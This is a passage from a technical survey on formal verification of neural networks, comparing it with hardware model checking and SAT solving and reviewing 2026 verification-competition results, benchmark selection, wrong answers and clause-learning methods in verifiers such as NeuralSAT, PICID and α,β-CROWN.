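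The competition also confirmed that checking an invariant is much easier than finding one. Bit-level tools had to supply a certificate for each proof, and an independent program checked it. Checking all the bit-level answers took 33 hours, while finding them took 900. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that the certificates were compact and needed minimal extra work to verify.

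### Why layers are not modules

Verifying a feedforward network resembles bounded model checking with one time step per layer. The network stops after its last layer, so the bounded check is complete without an invariant. In this respect, networks are easier to verify than hardware.

But IC3's methods don't carry over to the layers of a neural network. In a circuit, every set describes the same registers and every step uses the same logic, so IC3 can try a clause from one set on the next and stop when two sets are the same. Each layer of a network has its own weights, and the seventh neuron of one layer has no particular relation to the seventh neuron of the next. So a fact about one layer doesn't indicate what holds at the next, and the sets have nothing to converge to.

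Trained networks also lack module boundaries. A verifier can split a network between any two layers, but nobody has specified what the values passed between them should be. Training doesn't give those values an agreed meaning that an engineer could use to write a contract.

The verifier can compute a contract instead. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that cuts a network into a few parts and uses bounds on the neurons at each cut as the assumption for the next part. In the paper's example, bound propagation shows that a neuron at the cut lies between −5 and 5, which is too loose to prove the property. Sample inputs produce values only between −2 and 2, so CoVeNN tries a range in between, −3 to 3. The underlying verifier can't prove that range but does prove −4 to 4, which is enough to complete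 the proof for the second part.

Duong and colleagues tested 140 robustness properties on seven networks for image tasks, the largest with 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN proved 95 of them. NeuralSAT, the verifier CoVeNN used, proved 14 on its own, and α,β-CROWN proved 11. Much of the gain came from splitting the networks into parts that fit in the graphics card's 24 GB of memory, since the whole networks often did not. Refining the contract also helped, since CoVeNN proved only 45 properties with the initial, loose bounds.

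Trained networks can therefore be split into parts for a proof without being modified, even if no designer defined the boundaries. But these contracts lack much of what makes hardware interfaces valuable. The rule "never write while the buffer is full" applies to all data and remains useful after one team redesigns its block. CoVeNN's bounds apply only to small changes to one image, so the next image needs new ones. They also limit each neuron separately and lose any relation between neurons, as the interval bounds did in the two-neuron example.

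### Networks inside a control loop

A controller network reads the state of a physical system, such as its position and speed, and outputs an action that changes the state. Because this forms a loop, verification again needs an invariant. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Zhou and Tripakis (2024) prove safety over unlimited time in this setting. Their controller has no memory, so all the changing state is in the environment.

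The controller's inputs and outputs also have physical meanings, so engineers can write a contract for it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network alone from a safety property of the whole system. A network verifier, Marabou, proves that the network meets the specification, and a general theorem prover handles the rest of the system. The same specification can guide training. This is the assume-guarantee reasoning that hardware engineers use, with the whole network treated as one block.

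Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. A simple case is a cart at distance x from its target. Without control, x would grow by a fifth at each step. The controller adds a push u, so the next position is 1.2x + u, where

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1).

This network with two ReLUs outputs a push of −0.7x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Let V(x) = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). While the push is below its limit, the next position is 0.5x, so V halves. Once |x| exceeds about 1.43, the push is at its limit and the next distance from the target is 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| < 5. V therefore falls at every step from any starting point closer than 5, except the target itself, and the set |x| < 5 is an inductive invariant.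 Farther out, the controller is too weak to bring the cart back.

The controller, the cart's motion and V consist entirely of ReLUs and linear functions, so they can be combined into a single feedforward network that takes x and outputs the change in V. If an ordinary network verifier proves that this output is negative, that one-step proof covers runs of any length.

Two benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues used in the 2026 verification competition have this form.

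| | LSNC-ReLU | cersyve |
|---|---|---|
| System | drone moving in two dimensions | common control tasks |
| State dimensions | 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Network parameters | 275 | about 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Questions | 80 | 12 |
| Proved / refuted | 68 / 12 | 6 / 6 |
| Tools that settled every question | 2 | 3 |

For LSNC-ReLU, researchers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, V. Each question concerns the states in a ring where V lies between two given values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, with an average time limit of about half a minute. The other tools proved none of them, even though the questions involve only 275 parameters.

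Each cersyve network contains a safety certificate, which marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must show that no state in the set violates the safety constraint and that no step leaves the set. These checks cover the entire bounded state space, so the proofs are closer to hardware proofs than local robustness proofs are. Some certificates in the benchmark come straight from initial training, and others were tuned further. One would expect the even split between proofs and counterexamples if the tuning determined which certificates were valid.

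These successes depend on training a certificate, either together with the controller or for an existing one, with methods designed to make the proof succeed. When a check fails, the counterexample can guide further training. The networks are also tiny, with at most six inputs, and the proof requires a model of the system they control. In LSNC-ReLU that model is a small network trained to approximate how the drone moves, so the proof applies to a real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

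Researchers have also applied this method to hardware. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe and colleagues train a small network to serve as the proof that a circuit has a liveness property, then round its weights and use a solver to check it against every possible step of the circuit. On 194 hardware problems, with time limits of up to five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial model checker. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* extends the method to safety properties, where it matches but does not beat the best existing tools. The solver can verify these networks because they are small and can be retrained whenever the check fails, neither of which is true of a network trained for some other task.

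Without a certificate, a verifier can still follow a closed loop for a fixed number of steps, as in bounded model checking. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which checks that every run reaches a goal region and avoids unsafe states within a set number of steps. Many earlier tools analyse the controller and the physical system separately, which can lose the connection between them. Suppose the cart starts between −1 and 1 and the push lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Adding the two ranges gives a next position between −1.7 and 1.7, as if the cart were drifting away, although it actually ends up between −0.5 and 0.5.

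CLIPPER avoids this by joining all the steps into one large network. It encloses each non-linear function in the physical model between two linear ones, much as the triangle relaxation does for a ReLU. If the bounds are too loose, it splits on an unstable neuron or on the range of a state variable. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they still call scalability the central obstacle, because current solvers cannot handle the network sizes and physical models of real autonomous systems. Following the loop for 20 steps requires 20 copies of the controller, while a certificate needs only one. A controller with 50 unstable neurons could therefore contribute 1,000 unstable neurons to the 20-step problem.

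## Neural network verifiers from 2017 to 2026: what they can prove

The ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of 45 aircraft-advisory networks, provides the longest record of how verifiers have improved. Each network has 300 neurons, and the lowest of its five outputs determines the turn advice. Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

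The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT took one to three seconds on most of the first fifty. A query that took two days in 2017 now runs at least 1,500 times faster.

New hardware explains only part of this. The verifier nnenum ran without a graphics processor (GPU) and still settled 183 of the questions, with one wrong answer. Its machine had 64 virtual processors, so it used at most about two hours of processor time on any question. If Reluplex ran for two days on one processor, it used over twenty times as much. Even if nnenum's processors were somewhat faster, better algorithms must have provided roughly a tenfold speedup on the slowest questions.

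SAT solving went through a similar change around 2000. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, recall that CDCL solvers handled formulas from bounded model checking up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. Those formulas had tens of thousands of variables and came from an application where people already needed answers. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny compared with most networks in use, so the parallel depends on how well verifiers do on other networks.

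### The 2026 competition

The competition's regular track tested 13 tools on 3,373 questions from 24 benchmarks. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for each right answer and lost 150 for each wrong one.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
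| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

α,β-CROWN also settled all 245 questions in a smaller second track.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It first runs an attack that starts from a permitted input and repeatedly changes it to move the network's output towards a wrong one. If the attack fails, SuperSimple computes bounds with two standard forms of bound propagation, and if these are too loose it returns "unknown". It never splits a problem into cases, so it cannot prove the property of the two-neuron network in the opening section.

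SuperSimple, which uses only an attack and one pass of bounds, found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but 27% as many proofs. Counterexamples are therefore often easy to find, and the more complex methods in the leading tools matter mostly for proofs. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 questions, so about half of that benchmark still requires more than these two steps.

The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 questions, all about networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls slightly, to 91%, but SuperSimple's falls to 32%. The official scores avoid this distortion by weighting every benchmark equally.

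### A verifier written in two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted and the AI wrote the code. Vibecheck combines several published techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they describe as "maybe new". It settled 98% as many questions as α,β-CROWN, whose developers have built it up through a series of papers since 2018, and gave no wrong answers. The same group entered its older tool, nnenum, in only about half of the benchmarks, and it settled 1,378 questions.

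Building a competitive verifier apparently no longer takes years once the methods are known. This matters because engineering was a large part of the SAT revolution. Fichte and colleagues attribute the success of Chaff, a solver from 2001, to an unprecedented balance between sophisticated algorithms and efficiency on real computers. If AI agents can do this kind of work in weeks, network verification could make the kind of progress SAT solving made after Chaff in much less time.

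Vibecheck had a favourable start, however. Bak has built verifiers and helped run the competition for years, α,β-CROWN's code is public, and many of the benchmarks had appeared in earlier competitions. The builders therefore had good examples to follow and could test each change quickly, with more feedback than most programming tasks offer.

Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN settled nearly the same number of questions on two image-classifier benchmarks with 200 questions each. Vibecheck settled 158 on CIFAR-100 to α,β-CROWN's 160, and 178 on TinyImageNet to its 177. Tools with such different histories would be less likely to score so closely if code quality were the main obstacle. The remaining questions probably need better methods, and Vibecheck is much weaker evidence that AI systems can invent those quickly.

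### How people chose the questions

The 94% figure can't be applied to neural network questions in general, partly because it depends on time limits that the organisers set for the competition's convenience. They normally allow six hours per benchmark, which 186 questions of 116 seconds each fill almost exactly. A safeNLP question gets 20 seconds and a typical image question gets 100. A company that had to certify one aircraft controller could let a verifier run for weeks, and with that much time verifiers might easily settle some of the questions that timed out.

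Some benchmarks leave out the easy questions. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed the images that basic bound propagation could handle. SuperSimple consequently proved nothing on either benchmark, although it settled 149 of 150 questions about malware classifiers. For the vision transformers, the proposers also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. Success rates on these benchmarks therefore cover only difficult cases, and a tool might do much better on randomly chosen images.

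In other cases, proposers made the networks easier to verify. They gave the vision transformers few layers and attention heads and replaced one type of normalisation with another. They replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 object detector with a much smaller network. For a database index, they trained one network instead of a tree of networks, because verifiers could not handle the switch from one network to the next. Such changes are normal in a young field, but early SAT solvers had to work on formulas from model checking that had not been made easier for them.

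The competitors also largely choose the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24, and a benchmark entered the regular track only if at least half of the participants voted for it. Developers also tune their tools to the benchmarks. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) instead ran verifiers as supplied, as an ordinary user would, on 79 image classifiers. They found that no tool was best throughout, since strong tools often solved different problems. A tool's competition score may therefore overstate what a new user would get from it and understate what all the tools could solve together.

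### Why the number of inputs matters

A network's number of parameters (its weights and biases) is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify, although people usually describe a network's size this way.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
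| sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

In seven of the regular track's benchmarks, the networks have at most 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 1,470 of the 1,471 questions about them. Overall it failed on 209 questions, 206 of which concern image networks with at least 784 inputs. Filtering explains part of this gap, because it made several of the image benchmarks harder, but there are also two mathematical reasons to expect it.

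Splitting the input region instead of the neurons is practical only when the network has few inputs. Cutting each of five input ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a GPU can process in large batches. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each range in half would give about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

Second, small uncertainties add up. Suppose a neuron's weights have an average size of 0.02, and each input may move by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. With five inputs, the neuron's sum can move by at most 0.0004 in either direction. With 3,072 inputs, it can move by up to 0.24, which is much more likely to take it across zero and make the neuron unstable.

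The 18 proofs for VGG16, a well-known image classifier, are an achievement for a network with 138 million parameters, but they don't show that verifiers can handle networks of that size in general. The questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. When only one pixel can change, the region has very few dimensions, and in the first layer only the few neurons whose filters cover that pixel are affected. Most of the parameters then multiply values that change little or not at all. When every pixel can change, the difficulty depends on how far, and almost any network is nearly linear over a small enough range. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of the 200 questions about them.

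### Wrong answers

The competition can check a counterexample by running the network on it. It has no such check for a claimed proof, so it counts the proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, 1,135 times in all. Agate, a new tool, accounted for 955 of these, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose makers hide counterexamples where ordinary attacks miss them.

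False proofs can go unnoticed on benchmarks with few counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall, proved 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that this version may not expose unsound verifiers. Nobody has refuted ACT's answers on this benchmark, but it gave ten wrong answers on others, so 123 is the safer figure. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, sometimes answers "proved" without a proof. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox earned credit for 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions and received no penalties.

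Early SAT competitions had the same weakness. Organisers could check satisfying assignments but not claims that a formula was unsatisfiable. They have required proofs of such claims since 2013, according to Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*. The organisers of the network competition call the same requirement a longer-term goal.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after every operation, so a property proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs. Under the 2026 rules, a tool earns full points for a counterexample whose output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample does not refute another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to the same question and both score. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues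 that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software that runs a network. It provides 912 test problems for tools that analyse the C code itself, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

### How far this is from deployed language models

VGG16 has the most parameters of any network in the 2026 competition. Its benchmark dates from 2022, so the competition's maximum network size has not grown in four years. The 110-layer image network in the 2025 CoVeNN experiments is deeper. The proofs for both networks concern robustness to small changes to individual images.

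Language models are far larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released with public weights in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The competition's vision transformers are a closer comparison, since language models are also transformers, and Kimi K2 is about 13 million times as large as those. Researchers have started working on verifying language models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen titled *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*.

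The gap in properties is as large as the gap in sizes. The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, shows how much researchers currently have to leave out. One of its two datasets contains users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, which a chatbot should recognise so that it can answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries. For each relevant sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into 30 numbers, and the proposers drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier has to prove only that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

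The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new variant of the sentence may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample inside the box may be a point that no actual sentence produces. The verifiers proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted 662, but it is unclear how many of the refutations correspond to anything a user could type. Text has no known region as natural to verify as "every pixel within ε" of a photograph, which is at least a set of possible images.

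### SAT solvers on the same problems

Measuring progress properly requires running old and new programs on the same problems and machines. Biere, Fleury and colleagues did this for SAT in *The SAT Museum* (2023). They collected competition winners and other important solvers going back to 1992, repaired the old code, and ran every solver with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The table gives results from their 2024 update for the 400 formulas of the 2022 competition and for 5,355 formulas from many years of competitions.

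| Solver | Solved of 400 | Solved of 5,355 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 47 | 1,715 |
| MiniSat (2006) | 147 | 2,700 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 190 | 3,027 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 205 | 3,470 |
| Kissat (2021) | 284 | 3,953 |

The hardware was the same throughout, so the gains come entirely from better software. They were largest in the first decade, when the number of formulas solved in the larger collection more than tripled. Later solvers improved more slowly, with a noticeable jump every three to five years. Biere and colleagues wrote partly to refute some prominent researchers who had claimed that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades.

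They acknowledge that they all take part in or organise the SAT competitions, so they have an interest in showing progress. Developers also tune new solvers on old competition formulas, but the same trend appears in collections from 2002 to 2022, and a given year's winner could not have been tuned on formulas that appeared later. However, in their 2024 talk, Biere and colleagues asked whether teams now submit formulas that suit their own solvers. Network verification has the same problem to a greater degree.

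*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the effects of newer software and newer hardware. It tested three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, using about 200 formulas and a time limit of 900 seconds.

| | Old solvers (1996–2003) | New solvers (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37 to 73 solved | 77 to 106 solved |
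| 2019 computer | 71 to 93 solved | 188 to 195 solved |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so twenty years of progress in algorithms helped at least as much as twenty years of progress in hardware. Using new solvers on the new machine helped far more than either change alone. Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus" because it counted some wrong answers as solved, but added that correcting this makes the new solvers look even better.

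Network verification has no comparable measurement, and the organisers of its competition still list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year as an idea for the future. The ACAS Xu record comes closest, but it can no longer show improvement because three tools already solve every instance. By that measure, progress in the nine years since Reluplex looks much like progress in the first decade of CDCL. But within a few years, CDCL solvers could handle formulas that engineers needed to solve, whereas the networks that matter most in practice have grown much faster than the networks that verifiers can handle.

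The two fields also differ in how much they have benefited from GPUs. In 2023 Fichte and colleagues wrote that SAT solving had not yet benefited from the massive parallelism of hardware such as GPUs. One obstacle is that a clause learned in one part of the search can make another part unnecessary, so processors sharing the work must keep exchanging clauses. Bound propagation, by contrast, consists largely of matrix multiplications, which GPUs handle well, and a verifier can compute bounds for thousands of cases at once. The eight highest-ranked tools of 2026 all used machines with GPUs.

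A verifier could still do well without a GPU. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list PyRAT as third of seven tools, although it ran on a machine without one. But a substantial part of the recent progress probably came from moving the work to GPUs, which is a one-time gain. Further gains from hardware will depend on faster GPUs with more memory, which also allow companies to train larger networks.

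## Clause learning inside neural network verifiers

If gains from hardware run out, verifiers will have to search more efficiently. Clause learning is an obvious candidate because it contributed much to the success of SAT solvers. Researchers have built it into several neural network verifiers, and these are the most direct test so far of whether SAT-solving algorithms also work for neural networks.

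### From a refuted branch to a clause

As in the opening section's two-neuron example, each unstable neuron's phase, active or inactive, becomes a Boolean variable. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduced NeuralSAT with an example that has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and an output y:

h1 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

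y = −h1 + h2 − 1

The input x1 ranges from −1 to 1 and x2 from −2 to 2. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 0. Let a1 mean "h1 is active" and a2 mean "h2 is active". Bound propagation alone gives y ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT has to search for a counterexample.

1. It guesses that h2 is inactive. Then h2 = 0 and y is at most −1, which refutes the branch. NeuralSAT learns the clause (a2).
2. The clause forces h2 to be active, so x1 + x2 is at least 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 can't be negative, and the input to h1 is at least 0.5. NeuralSAT concludes that h1 is active too, without guessing.
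3. With both neurons active, y equals 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. No case remains, so the property holds.

Step 2 resembles unit propagation in a SAT solver. Inferring a2 from the clause takes almost no time, as it would in a SAT solver, but inferring a1 is slower because the verifier must compute new bounds for the network.

On larger networks, a refuted branch fixes the phases of many neurons, and the obvious clause to learn forbids exactly that combination. This clause is useless in the same search. For example, a verifier that refutes the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are inactive and neuron 2 is active would record (a1 ∨ ¬a2 ∨ a3). Every other branch of the search tree took the opposite phase at the split where it separated from this one, so it already makes one of these literals true and the clause excludes nothing new. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) make this point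 about their own method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. A learned clause saves work only if it omits some of the branch's phase choices, or if the verifier starts a new tree that splits the neurons in a different order.

### NeuralSAT and its restarts

NeuralSAT runs the CDCL loop around a bound propagation library. After each guess, it computes new bounds and infers the phase of every neuron the bounds make stable, which adds about 4% to the running time on average. When a branch fails, it traces the forced phases back to the guesses that led to them and learns a clause. After 300 branches or 50 seconds, it restarts with a different splitting order, and the clauses it has kept can exclude parts of the new search tree.

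Duong and colleagues tested the restarts on 60 hard robustness problems for image classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 with up to three restarts and 38 with none. The median number of guesses fell by 9%.

The gain is large, but the experiment doesn't show that learned clauses caused it. A restart also gives the splitting heuristic another chance to find a good order, which can help the search succeed even if nothing carries over. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would help little without the clauses, but they did not test restarts without them, and they never switched clause learning off. α,β-CROWN, which learned no clauses at the time, proved all 60.

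They also credit clause learning for NeuralSAT's lead over Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On the two benchmarks both tools could run, a 2021 version of Marabou without clause learning proved 173 properties and NeuralSAT proved 171. NeuralSAT's lead came entirely from larger image networks that Marabou could not handle, so faster bound computations may have contributed more to the lead than clause learning did.

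Duong and colleagues conjecture that NeuralSAT succeeds on large networks because the clauses it learns are short. In the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, learned clauses had 16 literals on average. A clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments, and they infer that the benefit grows with the network. But the total number of assignments grows just as fast, so a 16-literal clause excludes one assignment in 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, in a network of any size. It can rule out a larger share of the search only if the search keeps returning to the same 16 neurons.

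NeuralSAT later added neuron stabilisation, in which it tries to prove that a neuron keeps one phase on all permitted inputs, so that the search never has to split it. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) attributes a significant improvement to the combination of stabilisation, a parallel search and new restart strategies.

### Finding the guesses that matter

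PICID, a verifier built on Marabou, shortens clauses by examining why a branch failed. It relies on Farkas's lemma: if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is itself a contradiction. The weights form a certificate, which Marabou obtains as a by-product of solving its linear programs.

In the example above, suppose the solver had guessed first that h1 is inactive and then that h2 is inactive. The network requires that

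−h1 + h2 − 1 − y = 0.

A counterexample must have y > 0. The output h1 of a ReLU is never negative, and the second guess makes h2 at most 0. The left side is therefore below −1 and can't equal 0. This contradiction uses the guess about h2 but not the one about h1, so PICID can learn (a2) instead of the weaker (a1 ∨ a2). If the sum relies on a bound that Marabou derived earlier, PICID goes through that bound's proof in the same way until only guesses and the original constraints remain.

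In *Picid*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) connected Marabou to CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, which manages the guesses and clauses. They compared the combined verifier with plain Marabou on one processor core, allowing 90 minutes per question for ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark (questions) | Proofs: Marabou | Proofs: PICID | Counterexamples: Marabou | Counterexamples: PICID |
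|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 84 | 98 | 40 | 41 |
| cersyve (20) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| safeNLP (1,080) | 204 | 249 | 576 | 626 |
| MNIST digits (540) | 166 | 212 | 37 | 30 |

PICID was 2.5 to 6 times faster on properties that all versions proved. It did worse at finding counterexamples for MNIST, and it took nearly twice as long on average to find the ones it did. The comparison does not isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID replaced Marabou's whole search procedure, including part of the rule for choosing the next neuron.

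Like SAT solvers, PICID writes proofs that a separate program can check, and over 99.9% of them passed. PICID reported proving one cersyve property that Marabou had refuted, but the proof it wrote had a marked gap at the cases it could not justify. The checker also rejected proofs for two other cersyve properties.

Adapting the solver also makes a large difference. In preliminary tests by Isac and colleagues, the general-purpose SMT solver cvc5 settled no ACAS Xu question within two hours. PICID settled most of them but is still far slower than the leading verifiers.

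### Clauses as inequalities

α,β-CROWN takes a different route with a method called BICCOS, which turns refuted branches into linear inequalities, or cuts. It gives each unstable neuron a number z that is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active. To compute bounds quickly, it also allows fractions in between. If it refutes the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, it adds the cut

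z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In general, if the branch made the neurons in a set P active and those in a set N inactive, the cut is

(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The clause (a1 ∨ a3) states the same fact as the first cut, but a SAT solver can use it only after fixing one of the two neurons. The cut also excludes fractional values such as z1 = z3 = 0.3, so it can tighten bounds in branches where the verifier has split neither neuron.

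A cut that lists every guess on its branch has the same weakness as the corresponding clause, so BICCOS tries to strengthen it. It scores each guess by how much the bound improved when the verifier made that guess. It then drops some of the lowest-scoring guesses that don't affect the current bound and recomputes the bound. If the new bound still refutes the branch, the shorter cut is valid, and BICCOS tries to shorten it further. BICCOS also merges cuts. For example, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0 together imply that neuron 1 is inactive, which is a resolution step.

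A cut is of little use in the tree that produced it, so BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees before the main search, keep the cuts from all of them, and then continue with one tree.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of each part by switching it on and off in the same verifier. The table gives the percentage of images for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness. The last column gives the percentage that might be provable because no counterexample is known.

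| Networks | No cuts | Strengthened cuts | Plus several trees | Automatic choice | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| OVAL22 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

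This is the clearest evidence that learning from refuted branches helps a leading verifier. Strengthened cuts raised the share by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points on all ten benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues tested. The cuts closed the whole gap on the MNIST network but only about an eighth of it on CIFAR-100.

The several-tree search raised the share on two of the ten benchmarks and lowered it on four, although its designers write that it significantly boosts performance. The automatic setting may also add generic cuts from an integer programming solver. On OVAL22, generic cuts alone reached 83.3%, compared with 73.3% for learned cuts. On the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, learned cuts helped but the generic cuts gave no improvement.

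### Probing neurons for new facts

The methods so far learn only from branches that the search refutes. Modern SAT solvers also pause the search now and then to look for new facts, which is called inprocessing. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, July 2026) brought this idea to network verifiers.

Their method assumes each unstable neuron is active and computes quick bounds, then does the same assuming it is inactive. In the example of h1 and h2, assuming h2 is inactive leads to a contradiction, so h2 must be active everywhere. Assuming h2 is active forces h1 to be active, which gives the clause (¬a2 ∨ a1). The method collects such implications in a graph and uses a SAT solver to check each new branch against them.

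Probing also tightens bounds. If y is at most −1 in one phase of a neuron and at most 0.5 in the other, then y is at most 0.5 overall. In the example, this improves the original bound of 1 without branching.

The method then uses the graph to shorten learned clauses. If a refuted combination contains both "h2 active" and "h1 active", the second condition follows from the first, so the method can drop it. When the graph alone can't shorten a combination, the method adds its phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, and stops as soon as the bounds give a contradiction. Whenever the search establishes new phases that hold everywhere, the method probes the remaining neurons again.

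Davis and Wu added this to two verifiers, Marabou with PICID's clause learning and α,β-CROWN with BICCOS. Marabou ran on four processor cores with a limit of 20 minutes per question, while α,β-CROWN ran on 96 cores and an A100 GPU with a limit of between 200 and 360 seconds.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proofs | Timeouts | Branches per proof | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 40 → 15 | 1,724 → 795 | 142 → 76 |
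| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 122 → 85 | 16 → 13 | 13 → 38 |
| Marabou, safeNLP | 242 → 266 | 238 → 235 | 3,983 → 2,309 | 43 → 26 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 9 → 8 | 2,447 → 1,583 | 5.1 → 4.3 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 18 → 16 | 4,434 → 2,713 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 35 → 33 | 9,096 → 2,652 | 17.9 → 16.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 26 → 22 | 1,684 → 1,763 | 31.0 → 30.0 |

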